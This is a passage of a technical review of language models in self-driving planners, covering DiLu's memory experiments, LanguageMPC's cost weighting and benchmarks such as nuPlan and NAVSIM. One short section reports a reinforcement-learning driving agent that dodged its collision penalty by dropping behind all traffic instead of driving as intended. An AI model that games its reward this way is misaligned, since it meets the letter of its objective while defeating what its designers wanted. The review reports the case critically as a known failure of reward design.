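# Language-model commonsense in self-driving trajectory planners, and how it compares with classical planning

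## How a self-driving car plans its path, and what language models were expected to add

A self-driving car converts sensor data into steering and acceleration many times a second. Its planner is the software that decides where the car should be over the next few seconds, usually by producing a trajectory, which is a list of positions with a time for each. Since 2023, several research groups have connected planners to large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which can answer questions and reason in words. The groups hoped LLMs would add driving commonsense, meaning general knowledge about traffic, people and objects that they can apply to scenes they were never trained to drive in. How much this knowledge helps depends on what planners could already do without it.

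### The layers of a driving system

*A Survey on Large Language Model-empowered Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the conventional self-driving system into four modules. Perception finds lanes, signals and other road users in the sensor data. Prediction estimates where those road users will move next. Planning sets the path of the ego vehicle, the car the system drives, and control works the steering and pedals to keep the car close to that path.

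*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning into three layers: route planning (which roads to take, a problem that shortest-path search has largely solved), behaviour planning (whether to follow, change lane or yield) and trajectory planning (exact positions and times). In a left turn across traffic, for example, perception detects an oncoming car 60 metres away, and prediction estimates that it will reach the junction in four seconds. Behaviour planning then chooses between going and yielding. If it chooses to yield, trajectory planning computes a smooth stop at the line, and control applies the brakes. The main alternative to this layered design is an end-to-end system, in which one large network maps sensor input directly to a trajectory or to control commands.

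Zhu and colleagues find language models in all four modules and in end-to-end systems. Within planning, the behaviour layer is the natural place for one, because a decision such as whether to yield is easier to put into words than the steering angle needed in 0.3 seconds. In *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023), the model chooses a meta-action, a coarse decision such as "slow down" or "change lane left" that another program turns into motion. In *LanguageMPC* (Sha, Mu and colleagues, 2023), it adjusts the goals and weights of an optimising controller. A language model can also write the trajectory's coordinates itself, or form the reasoning part of an end-to-end model that takes in camera images. Hu and colleagues observe that learned methods of every kind have mostly stayed in the upper layers, with conventional methods underneath as a safety layer.

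### The planners that were already there

A classical planner uses explicit rules, search or optimisation, and no learned driving behaviour. Hand-written rules drove cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American government contest for driverless vehicles, as Hoel, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making*, recall. The rule that turns up most often in the work on language models is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, devised to reproduce motorway jams. It takes in the car's speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead and the speed $\Delta v$ at which the gap is closing, and gives out an acceleration:

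$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^* = s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $a$ the maximum acceleration, $b$ a comfortable braking rate, $s_0$ the gap in standing traffic and $T$ the time gap the driver keeps. The first two terms in the bracket bring the car towards its desired speed. The last term brakes it when the actual gap is smaller than the desired gap $s^*$.

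Treiber and colleagues list typical values of $v_0$ = 120 km/h, $T$ = 1.6 s, $a$ = 0.73 m/s², $b$ = 1.67 m/s² and $s_0$ = 2 m. With these values, if a car is 50 metres behind another and both are travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s), the desired gap is 42 metres and the acceleration is almost exactly zero. If the car ahead is travelling at only 72 km/h, $\Delta v$ is 5 m/s, the desired gap rises to about 99 metres, and the formula gives −2.3 m/s², which is firm braking. The formula represents the object ahead only by its gap and closing speed, so it treats a queue at a light and a wrecked car the same way.

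IDM also cannot change lanes. A companion rule, MOBIL, permits a lane change if the car behind in the new lane would not have to brake too hard and the cars involved would gain enough acceleration in total. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, simulates a few IDM-based candidate trajectories, scores them and follows the highest-scoring one.

Optimisation replaces the fixed formula with a cost. Hu and colleagues set out the general problem, which comes to this, with $x_k$ for the vehicle's state at step $k$ and $u_k$ for the controls:

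$$\min_{u}\ \Big[J_{\text{end}}(x_N)+\sum_{k<N}J(x_k,u_k)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\ \ x_k\in\Omega_{\text{free}}$$

together with upper and lower limits on both. The function $f$ describes how the vehicle moves, $\Omega_{\text{free}}$ is the space without collisions, and $J$ adds up whatever the designer dislikes: deviation from a reference path, harsh braking, closeness to other cars. $J_{\text{end}}$ does the same for the state in which the plan ends. Model predictive control (MPC) solves this problem over a short horizon, applies the first control, and then solves it again from fresh measurements. It takes in the current state, the predicted paths of others and a set of weights, and gives out accelerations and steering angles.

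This makes MPC a clear example of a grounded planner, one that computes its output from measured geometry and vehicle dynamics and checks it against them. The difficult part is designing the cost function $J$. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, note that a cost function that yields human-like driving is hard to write and takes a lot of engineering to tune. Sha and colleagues add that no single set of weights suits every situation.

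Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) takes in the current traffic state and a simulator of how traffic responds, and gives out the next action. It repeats four steps for as long as its time budget allows. In selection it follows the existing tree of possible futures to a point that deserves more effort; in expansion it adds an action there. In simulation it plays the situation forward to estimate how well that action turns out, and in backpropagation it carries the estimate back up the branch and updates every node on the way. The tree grows lopsided as a result, with most of the work in the promising parts, as *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) explains for board games. Hoel and colleagues give the usual selection rule, which picks the action with the highest value of

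$$Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $s$ now stands for the traffic state, $Q$ is the average result of action $a$ so far, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried it, $N(s)$ counts all tries from that state, and $c$ sets the appetite for exploring. Suppose "change left" averages 0.6 after 40 tries and "keep lane" 0.5 after 5. With $c$ = 0.5 the totals are 0.75 and 0.94, so the search looks at "keep lane" next, even though its average is lower.

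Reinforcement learning moves the trial and error into training. The quantity to maximise is the discounted return, $r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$, where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A deep Q-network (DQN) takes in the positions and speeds of nearby cars and gives out one number $Q(s,a)$ for each available action, its estimate of the return that follows. The car takes the action with the highest number. After each step in the simulator, from state $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the training program forms a target and shifts the network's weights $\theta$ to shrink the squared error:

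$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-),\qquad \text{loss}=\big(y-Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2$$

$\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights, used so that the target doesn't move at every step. If the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the best estimate in the next state is 8, the target is 8.2, and a current estimate of 7 moves up towards it. According to Hoel and colleagues, the method still needs a great many samples and has trouble linking an early decision to a much later result.

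Search and reinforcement learning both optimise the reward as specified, which may not match what the designer intended. *Drive Like a Human* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a reinforcement-learning agent on a simulated motorway that avoided the heavy penalty for collisions by braking at the start, dropping behind all the other cars and then driving along the empty road. The paper's search-based agent changed lanes with no car in front of it, probably because its objective valued a lane change and a steady speed equally.

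Imitation learning needs no reward. A network learns to predict, from a recorded scene, what the human driver did next. Its typical failure is covariate shift, which starts when a small error puts the car slightly off any path a human drove. The network has no examples from there, so its next error is larger. More data fixes this only slowly. Sha and colleagues cite ChauffeurNet, an imitation planner for which 30 million samples were not enough to learn an optimal policy.

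### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Covariate shift also explains why the type of test matters so much. An open-loop test compares the planned trajectory with the one a human driver took, commonly as an average distance in metres, then moves to the next recorded moment regardless of what the planner chose. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives in a simulator, so its mistakes affect the situations it faces next. Open-loop tests can underrate or overrate a planner. One that waits safely behind a parked van scores badly if the human went round it, while one that ignores its surroundings and extends its recent motion scores well on any straight road.

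nuScenes is a set of 1,000 recorded scenes, each about 20 seconds long, with images from six cameras. Researchers use it mostly for open-loop tests. Dauner and colleagues (2024) point out in *NAVSIM* that about 75% of its scenarios are straight driving, and that a small network with no perception, given only the car's own motion as input, reached state-of-the-art distance errors on nuScenes.

Two of the closed-loop test beds, highway-env and SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), use no cameras or real recordings. In highway-env, a lightweight motorway simulator, the experimenter sets the number of lanes and the density of traffic. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, moves each vehicle individually through a network of roads, junctions and signals.

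nuPlan starts from real traffic: 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, with a simulator that lets the planner depart from the recording. Its closed-loop score averages progress, comfort, speed limits and safety margins, then multiplies the result by penalty factors, so that one collision at fault can reduce a scenario to zero. In its reactive mode the surrounding cars follow IDM along the lane centres, while pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded paths.

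Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues built InterPlan on nuPlan because ordinary recordings contain so few rare events (*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, 2024). They added obstacles, pedestrians and new destinations to real scenes to make 80 scenarios. There are ten of each of eight types: construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, parked vehicles to nudge around, parked vehicles to overtake through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. A harder variant with 80 more scenarios appeared in *World Models as Adversaries* (2026).

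NAVSIM falls between the two types of test. The planner receives real sensor data once and produces a four-second trajectory, which it cannot revise. A simulator then drives that trajectory while the other road users follow their recorded paths, and the score is based on collisions, road departures, progress and comfort instead of distance from the human driver's path. Dauner and colleagues also removed the easy scenes. Holding speed and direction constant scored 79% on the unfiltered data but only 22% on the remaining scenes, where human drivers scored 95%. Researchers in 2026 use a second version with more checks, including traffic lights and lane keeping, as in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026).

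Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test for camera-based systems in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated streets. According to *CLEAR* (2026), it has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with its own dangerous situation, and gives separate results for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs.

### The argument of 2023

The argument for using language models began with the long tail, the many driving situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Fu and colleagues gave the example of a pickup truck carrying traffic cones across a junction. A person would recognize the cones as cargo, but a driving system that has learned to treat cones as roadworks may brake hard. Developers can add a rule for cones on vehicles, but the system may then go wrong when cones on the ground really do close the road, and there will always be other cases that the rules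 don't cover.

Wen and colleagues criticized learned planners, using the example of a truck ahead that is about to lose its load. A human driver keeps back even without having met the situation before, while a data-driven planner needs many similar recordings and tends to overfit to those it has. They took up the computer scientist Yann LeCun's question of how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and answered that people drive using knowledge rather than data. Sha and colleagues used a more ordinary example, a left turn at a junction without signals, with a car coming the other way. Drivers know they must yield even when they could accelerate through, whereas a learned system typically needs elaborate rules or a carefully designed reward to do the same. The following year, Li, Katsumata and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, presented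 "knowledge-based" driving as a third stage after rules and learning.

The complaint about existing planners has held up fairly well. On InterPlan, PDM-Closed fell from 92 on common nuPlan scenarios to 42, and GameFormer, a learned planner, fell from 75 to 11, without any extra training for the new scenes. It is less clear that missing knowledge was the cause. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes at all, so in the lane-change scenarios it lacks a manoeuvre, whatever it may lack in understanding. (Giving plain IDM the MOBIL lane-change rule did not help overall, though: both versions scored 31.)

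The early demonstrations leave a similar doubt about whether language models supply the missing commonsense. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, a text-only OpenAI model, on the cone example by having a second model describe two photographs. GPT-3.5 correctly advised not slowing for cones in the truck bed and being cautious around cones scattered on the road. But the description of the first photograph already included the inference that the truck was probably taking the cones somewhere, so part of the commonsense came from the captioning model. They also described two cars meeting in a lane slightly wider than their combined width, where the right answer depended on a measurement of width. GPT-3.5 advised stopping, and changed its answer only after a human expert corrected it.

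Fu and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 drive in highway-env with no driving-specific training, and it passed more than 60% of its runs. In the same simulator, Wen and colleagues found that a language model without remembered examples completed none. The set-ups differ in several ways, but one difference that may help explain the gap is that Fu and colleagues gave the model tools that checked each possible action for conflicts with nearby cars. Working out which lane changes are safe is a good part of driving, and the tools did this for the model.

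To judge a reported gain, we need to know whether it comes from commonsense or from the tools, stored examples and controllers around the language model, and which planners it holds against. Beating a DQN that learned to stay well back from traffic is a much weaker result than beating PDM-Closed. Even PDM-Closed's high scores on nuPlan call for some caution, because the simulated traffic follows the same IDM formula as the planner. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced that traffic with learned drivers, the advantage of rule-based planners did not carry over.

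## Choosing manoeuvres from a text description and remembered cases

In DiLu (Wen et al., 2023), once per simulated second, GPT-3.5 picks one of five meta-actions: accelerate, keep speed, slow down, change lane left or change lane right. It works from a short text description of the scene, its general training and, optionally, a few remembered driving cases in the prompt. Removing those cases gives a fairly direct test of how well the model can drive on commonsense alone.

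### From description to action

A program reads the positions, speeds and accelerations of the ego vehicle and its neighbours from highway-env and inserts them into standard sentences. Wen and colleagues left out any hint of what other drivers intend or which of them is dangerous. An embedding model converts the text into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. DiLu compares this vector with those of the scenes in its memory and retrieves the closest few, each with the reasoning that led to a good decision in that scene.

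The prompt combines fixed instructions, the retrieved cases, the current description, the available actions and a driving intention, which by default is to drive safely and avoid collisions. GPT-3.5 writes out its reasoning step by step and finishes with the number of an action. A decoder reads the number and passes the action to the simulator. (Each decision takes 5 to 10 seconds of real time, so the simulated traffic has to wait.)

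A low-level controller converts the chosen action into vehicle motion. Guo, Dai and colleagues explain this step in *XMind* (2026), which presents a later system that uses the same simulator and the same five actions. GPT-3.5 never calculates a steering angle or the curve of a lane change.

One frame from the appendix of Wen and colleagues shows each step from text description to manoeuvre. The ego vehicle is 528.53 metres along the road, travelling at 16.02 m/s. Car 368 is ahead in the same lane, at 558.08 metres and 16.29 m/s. Car 568 is in the lane to the right, at 541.40 metres and 21.90 m/s. GPT-3.5 plans to check accelerating first, then keeping speed, then slowing down, and to consider lane changes with caution. It calculates a gap of 29.55 metres to car 368 and decides against accelerating because the two speeds are so similar. It finds keeping speed acceptable. Car 568 is 12.87 metres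 ahead and 5.88 m/s faster, so that gap will grow. GPT-3.5 concludes that a change to the right is safe and chooses it, and the controller carries it out.

The reasoning is sensible in outline but contains errors. GPT-3.5's output describes 29.55 metres as larger than the preferred following distance of 30 metres, and car 368 as 1.27 m/s faster immediately after a calculation that gives 0.27. It also omits whether any vehicle is approaching from behind in the right-hand lane.

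The same checklist and the same 30-metre preference recur in the appendix's other frames and in the remembered cases, so they probably come from the examples that people wrote by hand rather than from GPT-3.5's general knowledge. One of the remembered cases reaches the right action, slowing down, for the wrong reason. The car ahead is 22 metres away and almost 10 m/s slower, which leaves about two seconds before a collision, but the stored reasoning treats this distance as safe. The reason given for slowing down is that another car is 12 metres behind, even though that car is slightly slower than the ego vehicle and braking would bring it closer.

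### Learning from a crash

DiLu adds to its memory after each run. If the run ended without a collision, it stores a few of the decisions unchanged. If the run ended in a crash, DiLu gives GPT-4 the scene description and GPT-3.5's reasoning, and tells it that the action caused a collision. It then asks GPT-4 to explain the mistake, describe how to avoid it in future and correct the reasoning. DiLu stores the corrected reasoning so that it can retrieve it in similar scenes.

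In the published example, the ego vehicle was at 480.91 metres and car 408 was beside it in the lane to the right, at 481.25 metres. GPT-3.5 judged the distance appropriate, changed lanes and hit car 408. GPT-4 found the error, divided the 0.34-metre difference by the closing speed of 1.52 m/s to get a time to collision of 0.22 seconds, and replaced the lane change with braking.

However, GPT-4 did not correct a second misjudgement. The car ahead in the ego vehicle's lane was 51 metres away and only 1.15 m/s slower, so at constant speed the gap would have taken about 44 seconds to close. Both versions of the reasoning still reject keeping speed as too dangerous. The memory therefore stores a case where the answer is to brake, although keeping the same lane and speed would have been enough for the next second.

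The idea of storing corrections came from *Drive Like a Human*, which the same laboratory published a few months earlier. In that paper, Fu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 drive by repeatedly thinking, calling one of its safety-checking tools and reading the result. The prompt also included the previous decision and its explanation, to discourage the model from alternating between speeding up and slowing down. The memory kept only scenes in which the model's decision differed from an expert's.

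After the expert corrected its decision about two cars meeting in a narrow lane, GPT-3.5 stored the scene under a summary about two vehicles moving towards each other in the same lane. It later advised driving on in a narrow alley, where the cars' speeds and positions differed from those in the stored scene. The design was meant to achieve this kind of transfer, but the summary omits the width of the road, which is crucial. DiLu did not use the safety-checking tools and replaced the expert with GPT-4, so that the memory could grow without a person.

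### The memory experiments

Wen and colleagues tested DiLu on a four-lane motorway with fairly dense traffic. A run succeeded if the car made 30 decisions without a collision. Without remembered cases, no run succeeded, and the median run lasted fewer than five decisions.

The memory began with five hand-written cases and grew to 20 and then 40. With 40 cases, the median run lasted 25 decisions when the prompt included one retrieved case and 27 when it included three. With five retrieved cases, almost every run reached the end. More retrieved cases also helped in unfamiliar traffic. On a denser five-lane road, with 20 cases from the four-lane road in memory, the median fell from 13 decisions to 5 with three retrieved cases and from 30 to 23 with five.

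In a separate ablation, Wen and colleagues added successes and corrections to DiLu's memory, separately and together. DiLu started with 20 cases and a median of 10 decisions. Adding twelve successes raised the median to 24.5, and adding six corrections raised it to 21.5. Adding both also gave 24.5, with a slightly better worst run. The corrections did almost as well as the successes with half as many cases, but it's hard to say whether a correction is worth more than a success because the ablation did not compare equal numbers of each.

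They also filled one memory with 20 cases from CitySim, a dataset of real vehicle trajectories, and another with 20 from the simulator, highway-env. DiLu drove better with the CitySim cases than with no memory, and its performance held up better with them than with the simulator's cases when traffic became denser. This suggests that some of the knowledge in the cases is not specific to the simulator, as one would hope of knowledge expressed in words. But the driving still took place in highway-env, so the experiment gives little evidence of how DiLu would cope on a real road.

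### What the model knows without examples

Zero successful runs out of ten is an awkward result for a research programme that began with the commonsense of language models. GPT-3.5 can presumably state that a driver shouldn't move into an occupied lane, but in the case of car 408 it failed to recognize from two position figures that the lane was occupied. The remembered cases supply a procedure for interpreting such figures, along with thresholds such as the 30 metres, which is useful but closer to driving instruction than to commonsense.

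Later models need less of this instruction. In the densest of DiLu's three traffic settings, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-6-Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, completed 50% of runs when given only the current scene. Adding descriptions of the two preceding moments, but still no remembered cases from other runs, raised that to 66.7%. When they re-ran DiLu's method on GPT-6-Astra in the same setting, it succeeded in 46.7% of runs. The traffic differed between the two experiments, so the figures are not directly comparable, but there is no sign in them that DiLu's memory still helps much in that setting.

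A controlled experiment in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (Jia and Li, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about what the memories do. Jia and Li rebuilt DiLu's memory around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and tested it on a motorway merge in highway-env. They filled the memory from eight practice runs, then repeated the experiment with nine other sets of eight. They also tried prompts with irrelevant text in place of memories, and one with a single sentence telling the model to drive defensively and slow down when uncertain.

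| Added to the prompt | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| DiLu-style memory, best of ten practice sets | 67% |
| DiLu-style memory, the other nine sets | 11–37% |
| Irrelevant text | 80% |
| One sentence advising caution | 98% |

In Jia and Li's tests, the memory lowered the success rate by about 20 points on average over ten practice sets. If they had stopped after the first set, they would have reported a gain of 16 points. The irrelevant text helped because it made GPT-4o-mini brake earlier, and on this merge a script that always slows down also avoids 98% of collisions. A success rate that counts only collisions therefore can't distinguish good judgement from excessive caution.

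The best memory, however, still scored 67% when Jia and Li also required a reasonable speed, while the bare prompt scored 40% and the irrelevant text fell to 29%. Well-chosen cases can apparently do more than slow the car down, but eight practice runs seldom produce them. Two larger sets of 40 runs scored 54% and 60%, neither distinguishable from no memory.

How far this applies to DiLu itself is uncertain, because Jia and Li tested their own reconstruction, in a different scenario and with a weak model. With Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, every method avoided collisions in at least 90% of merges, which left little room for memory to help. The benefit also seems to depend on how often the model makes decisions. In a small trial, memory produced a gain of 40 points at one decision every two seconds, but a loss of 30 points at three decisions per second.

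Another of their tests is closer to what the early papers meant by commonsense. The car ahead taps its brakes twice, then brakes hard a few seconds later. An attentive driver could take the taps as a warning, drop back and then resume speed. A scripted driver that had been told whether the car ahead was dangerous or harmless passed every run. GPT-4o-mini passed none of the 20 dangerous runs with any of the memories, and none when the prompt included the moments with both taps. With the taps included, it avoided every crash but drove too slowly to reach the progress target, and it was often just as slow behind a harmless car.

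### Replacing the remembered text

DiLu retrieves cases by the similarity of their wording, but similarly worded cases may not be equally dangerous. Two descriptions may be nearly identical except that one gives a 30-metre gap and the other a 3-metre gap. Several later designs therefore describe past scenes by their geometry.

*Hybrid-Driving* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the remembered conversations with a graph of traffic scenes. It divides the ego vehicle's surroundings into four areas (front, rear, left and right) and calculates the shortest time to collision in each. An empty area gets level −1, and a time of four seconds or more gets level 0. Shorter times get levels from 1 to 4 (2.5 seconds, for example, gets level 2). The scene's risk is a weighted sum of the four levels.

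To build the graph, a driver that chose actions at random produced about 100,000 frames for each traffic setting. The graph records how often each action led from one scene to another. When the ego vehicle meets a new scene, the program finds the most similar scene $y$ in the graph and estimates the risk of each action $a$ from what followed:

$$\text{risk}(a)=\frac{\sum_j f_a(y\to z_j)\,\text{risk}(z_j)}{\sum_j f_a(y\to z_j)}$$

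Here $f_a(y\to z_j)$ is the number of times action $a$ led from scene $y$ to scene $z_j$. If slowing down led 30 times to a scene with risk 0.6 and ten times to one with risk 1.6, its risk is 0.85. A set of hand-written rules then removes plainly unreasonable actions, and GPT-3.5 chooses among those that remain, with the risk figures in its prompt. Over 40 runs per setting, the success rates were:

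| Version | 4 lanes, density 2 | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 5 lanes, density 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 7.5% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| With the graph | 17.5% | 22.5% | 15% |
| With the rules | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| With both | 80% | 72.5% | 45% |

(Wang and colleagues write 50% for the last figure, but their charts and reported margins over other methods both indicate 45%.) The graph also transferred well to other roads. When it was built only on the four-lane road, results were 2.5 and 5 points lower on the two five-lane roads.

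Most of the final success rate thus depends on knowledge from outside the language model. Wang and colleagues did not test a version in which a program takes the lowest-risk action that the rules allow. Without that test, we can't tell how much GPT-3.5 contributed to the 80%.

*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also uses remembered cases, but it retrieves the three with the most similar layout of cars, including where their current speeds will take them. Guo and colleagues' results with XMind provide some evidence for this approach. Their success rate was 73.3% when they retrieved cases by text alone, 80% by the spatial pattern of risk alone, and 83.3% by both.

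XMind also changes how a case enters the memory. In DiLu, GPT-4 proposes what the car should have done, and nobody checks whether it would have worked. Guo and colleagues return the simulator to the critical moment and try every available action under four variations of the surrounding traffic. After each action, two simple policies, one of them IDM, try to drive the next few seconds without crashing. An action counts as recoverable if at least one policy succeeds in every variation, and as dangerous if both fail in at least half of them. The memory keeps only moments that offered both kinds of action, because the choice mattered in those moments.

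While driving, GPT-6-Astra first chooses an action without the remembered cases. If a nearby car poses enough risk, XMind looks for a matching case. It asks the model to reconsider only when the action that worked best in that case differs from the model's choice, which keeps weakly related cases from interfering with a sound decision. Replacing the simulated trials with the model's own reflection lowered the success rate from 83.3% to 78.9%, so most of the benefit remains without the trials.

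XMind also drove more slowly than DiLu, averaging 10.7 to 11.7 m/s against 13.0 to 15.2 m/s. Given Jia and Li's results, this caution may explain part of its lead. In dangerous moments from real traffic recordings, using remembered cases lowered XMind's estimated risk by about two percentage points in two datasets but raised it slightly in a third, which contained the most extreme events.

*LUNA-AD* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses remembered cases in nuPlan, which includes junctions, traffic lights and pedestrians, instead of the motorway simulator. Its memory holds 10,200 cases, each storing probabilities for several actions, whereas DiLu stores one answer per case. To produce these probabilities, the large model DeepSeek-V3 is queried ten times about the same scene, with some randomness, and rates its confidence in each answer. An action's probability is its share of the total confidence.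 For example, if seven answers are to slow down, each with confidence 0.9, and three are to keep speed, each with confidence 0.7, the probability of slowing down is 6.3 / 8.4, or 75%.

A much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, learns from these cases and runs during driving. It retrieves three similar cases and outputs its own action probabilities in about 0.2 seconds. For every action with a probability of at least 10%, a conventional planner then searches for a good trajectory, using the scorer from PDM-Closed to assess safety, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. The final choice weighs each action's probability against the quality of its trajectory, so a less probable action can be chosen if its trajectory scores better.

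Yao and colleagues trigger reflection when the car stalls without good reason as well as when it crashes. This addresses a weakness in DiLu, whose memory receives corrections for recklessness but never for excessive caution. Reflection on failures in a separate set of 318 scenarios changed no score on the two nuPlan test sets by as much as one point. Retrieval had a larger effect. Without the three retrieved cases, performance dropped noticeably in traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle, although the small model's agreement with its teacher's preferred action fell only from 88.4% to 86.4%.

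## Setting the goals and weights of an optimising controller

In DiLu, a controller carries out the manoeuvre the language model chooses. LanguageMPC (Sha et al., first published in 2023 and later revised) gives the model less direct control. GPT-3.5 changes the cost function of an MPC, and the MPC then finds the acceleration and steering that minimise the cost. The cost function combines the model's decision with other goals, such as following the lane and staying clear of other cars, so the result depends on the weight of each.

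### The cost function

At each step of the planning horizon, LanguageMPC adds up a tracking cost, an action cost and a safety cost:

$$C = C_{\text{trk}} + C_{\text{act}} + C_{\text{saf}}$$

$$C_{\text{trk}} = \lVert X\rVert^2_{W_x} + \lVert V\rVert^2_{W_v} + \lVert \Theta\rVert^2_{W_\theta}$$

$$C_{\text{act}} = \lVert A-\hat A\rVert^2_{W_s} + \lVert \nabla A\rVert^2_{W_g} + \lVert \nabla^2 A\rVert^2_{W_l}$$

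$$C_{\text{saf}} = w_{\text{saf}} \sum_i (d_i - \hat d_i)^2$$

The notation $\lVert Z\rVert^2_W$ means the sum of the squared entries of $Z$, each multiplied by its own weight from $W$.

In the tracking cost, $X$ is the car's position, $V$ is its velocity, and $\Theta$ covers its steering angle and heading. These quantities have to be read as differences from a reference path, which a program draws without regard to signals or other traffic.

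In the action cost, $A$ consists of two controls, acceleration $a$ and steering angle $\theta$. The action bias $\hat A$ is the action that GPT-3.5 recommends, so $A-\hat A$ is the difference between the car's action and that recommendation. The terms $\nabla A$ and $\nabla^2 A$ measure how abruptly the controls change, and penalising them keeps the ride smooth.

In the safety cost, $d_i$ is the distance to vehicle $i$ and $\hat d_i$ the desired distance. The weight $w_{\text{saf}}$ is a single number.

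As printed, the safety cost squares the difference between a car's actual distance and the desired distance, so it penalises a car that is further away than desired as much as one that is too close by the same amount. It therefore matters which cars the controller includes, because an irrelevant one can distort the plan.

### What the language model sets

A program describes the road, the vehicles and the traffic rules in text. It also draws three smooth curves from the ego vehicle along the centre lines of the nearest lanes, and GPT-3.5 selects one as the reference path to follow. It then selects the most likely of three possible paths for each of the other vehicles. Finally, it gives every vehicle a 1 or a 0. This list, called a mask, sets the data of the vehicles marked 0 to zero before it reaches the controller.

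Sha and colleagues show this with an ego vehicle crossing a junction without signals. Vehicle 32 is turning left and has stopped to let the straight-ahead traffic pass, while vehicle 17 is driving slowly in front of the ego vehicle. GPT-3.5 infers that vehicle 32 is yielding and masks it out, but keeps vehicle 17. The plain MPC did not predict the yielding. Commonsense is useful here because vehicle 32's position alone doesn't show why it has stopped.

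The mask is also the riskiest setting. If vehicle 32 moved off after all, the safety cost would not include it until GPT-3.5 revised the mask, and GPT-3.5 makes a decision only every few seconds.

For the action bias, GPT-3.5 chooses from a set of intervals, and a program takes the midpoint. A braking interval from −4 to −2 m/s², for example, would give an acceleration of −3 m/s² in $\hat A$. Sha and colleagues avoid asking for an exact number because language models have limited sensitivity to precise numerical values. DiLu's transcripts support this reasoning, since GPT-3.5 made errors in them even in simple comparisons. *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) takes the precaution further by limiting the language model to discrete decisions and using separate MPC planners, each built for one behaviour, to produce the motion.

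GPT-3.5 also selects the weights from a fixed pool. The weights fall into four groups: tracking, following the advice ($W_s$), smoothness and safety. At the junction, GPT-3.5 decided not to overtake until the car had left the crossing, and reasoned that the controller should rely heavily on this decision because it came from a traffic rule. For a left turn across oncoming traffic, it selected a larger $W_s$ so that stopping to wait would outweigh keeping up with the reference path. The pool prevents GPT-3.5 from inventing an extreme weight, although it can still select the wrong one.

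### What a soft constraint can guarantee

A one-step example shows how the advice and the other goals combine. Suppose the car is already at its target speed, GPT-3.5 recommends an acceleration of −3 m/s², and the controller looks one second ahead. Accelerating at $a$ for one second puts the speed off target by $a$, so with the other terms left out, the cost is

$$w_v a^2 + w_s (a+3)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best acceleration:

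$$a = -\frac{3w_s}{w_v+w_s}$$

Given the same advice, the car brakes at only 0.5 m/s² with $w_v$ = 1 and $w_s$ = 0.2, but at 2.4 m/s² with $w_s$ = 4.

No finite weight produces the full 3 m/s². If the car had to brake at 2.8 m/s² to avoid a collision, $w_s$ would need to be at least 14, and the method does not ensure that the pool contains such a value or that GPT-3.5 selects it. This is why Sha and colleagues describe the guidance as soft constraints, which raise or lower the penalty on an action but never forbid it.

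Softness helps when the advice is wrong. Suppose GPT-3.5 recommends accelerating at 1 m/s² when a car ahead makes braking necessary, and we represent the need to brake with an extra safety cost of $5(a+3)^2$. Without any advice, the controller would brake at 2.5 m/s². With the bad advice, it still brakes at about 2.4 m/s² at $w_s$ = 0.2, but at only 1.1 m/s² at $w_s$ = 4. A weight low enough to resist bad advice also means the controller follows good advice only weakly, so choosing the weight is a safety decision.

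### Which part does the work

Sha and colleagues switched parts of the guidance on and off in 25 difficult SUMO scenes at junctions without signals and 25 at roundabouts. In the table, "scene selection" means the choice of paths and the mask.

| What GPT-3.5 sets | Junctions: overall cost | Junctions: collisions | Roundabouts: overall cost | Roundabouts: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain MPC) | 235.6 | 2 | 112.7 | 1 |
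| Scene selection | 218.5 | 2 | 112.8 | 1 |
| Action bias and weights | 167.8 | 0 | 110.5 | 0 |
| Both | 145.7 | 0 | 110.3 | 0 |

The action bias and weights account for most of the reduction in cost. At junctions, they lower the cost by 67.8 points on their own, compared with 17.1 for scene selection. At roundabouts, scene selection has almost no effect. The experiment always changes the bias and the weights together, so it can't separate their effects.

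The overall cost is the experiment's evaluation score, distinct from the cost that the MPC minimises:

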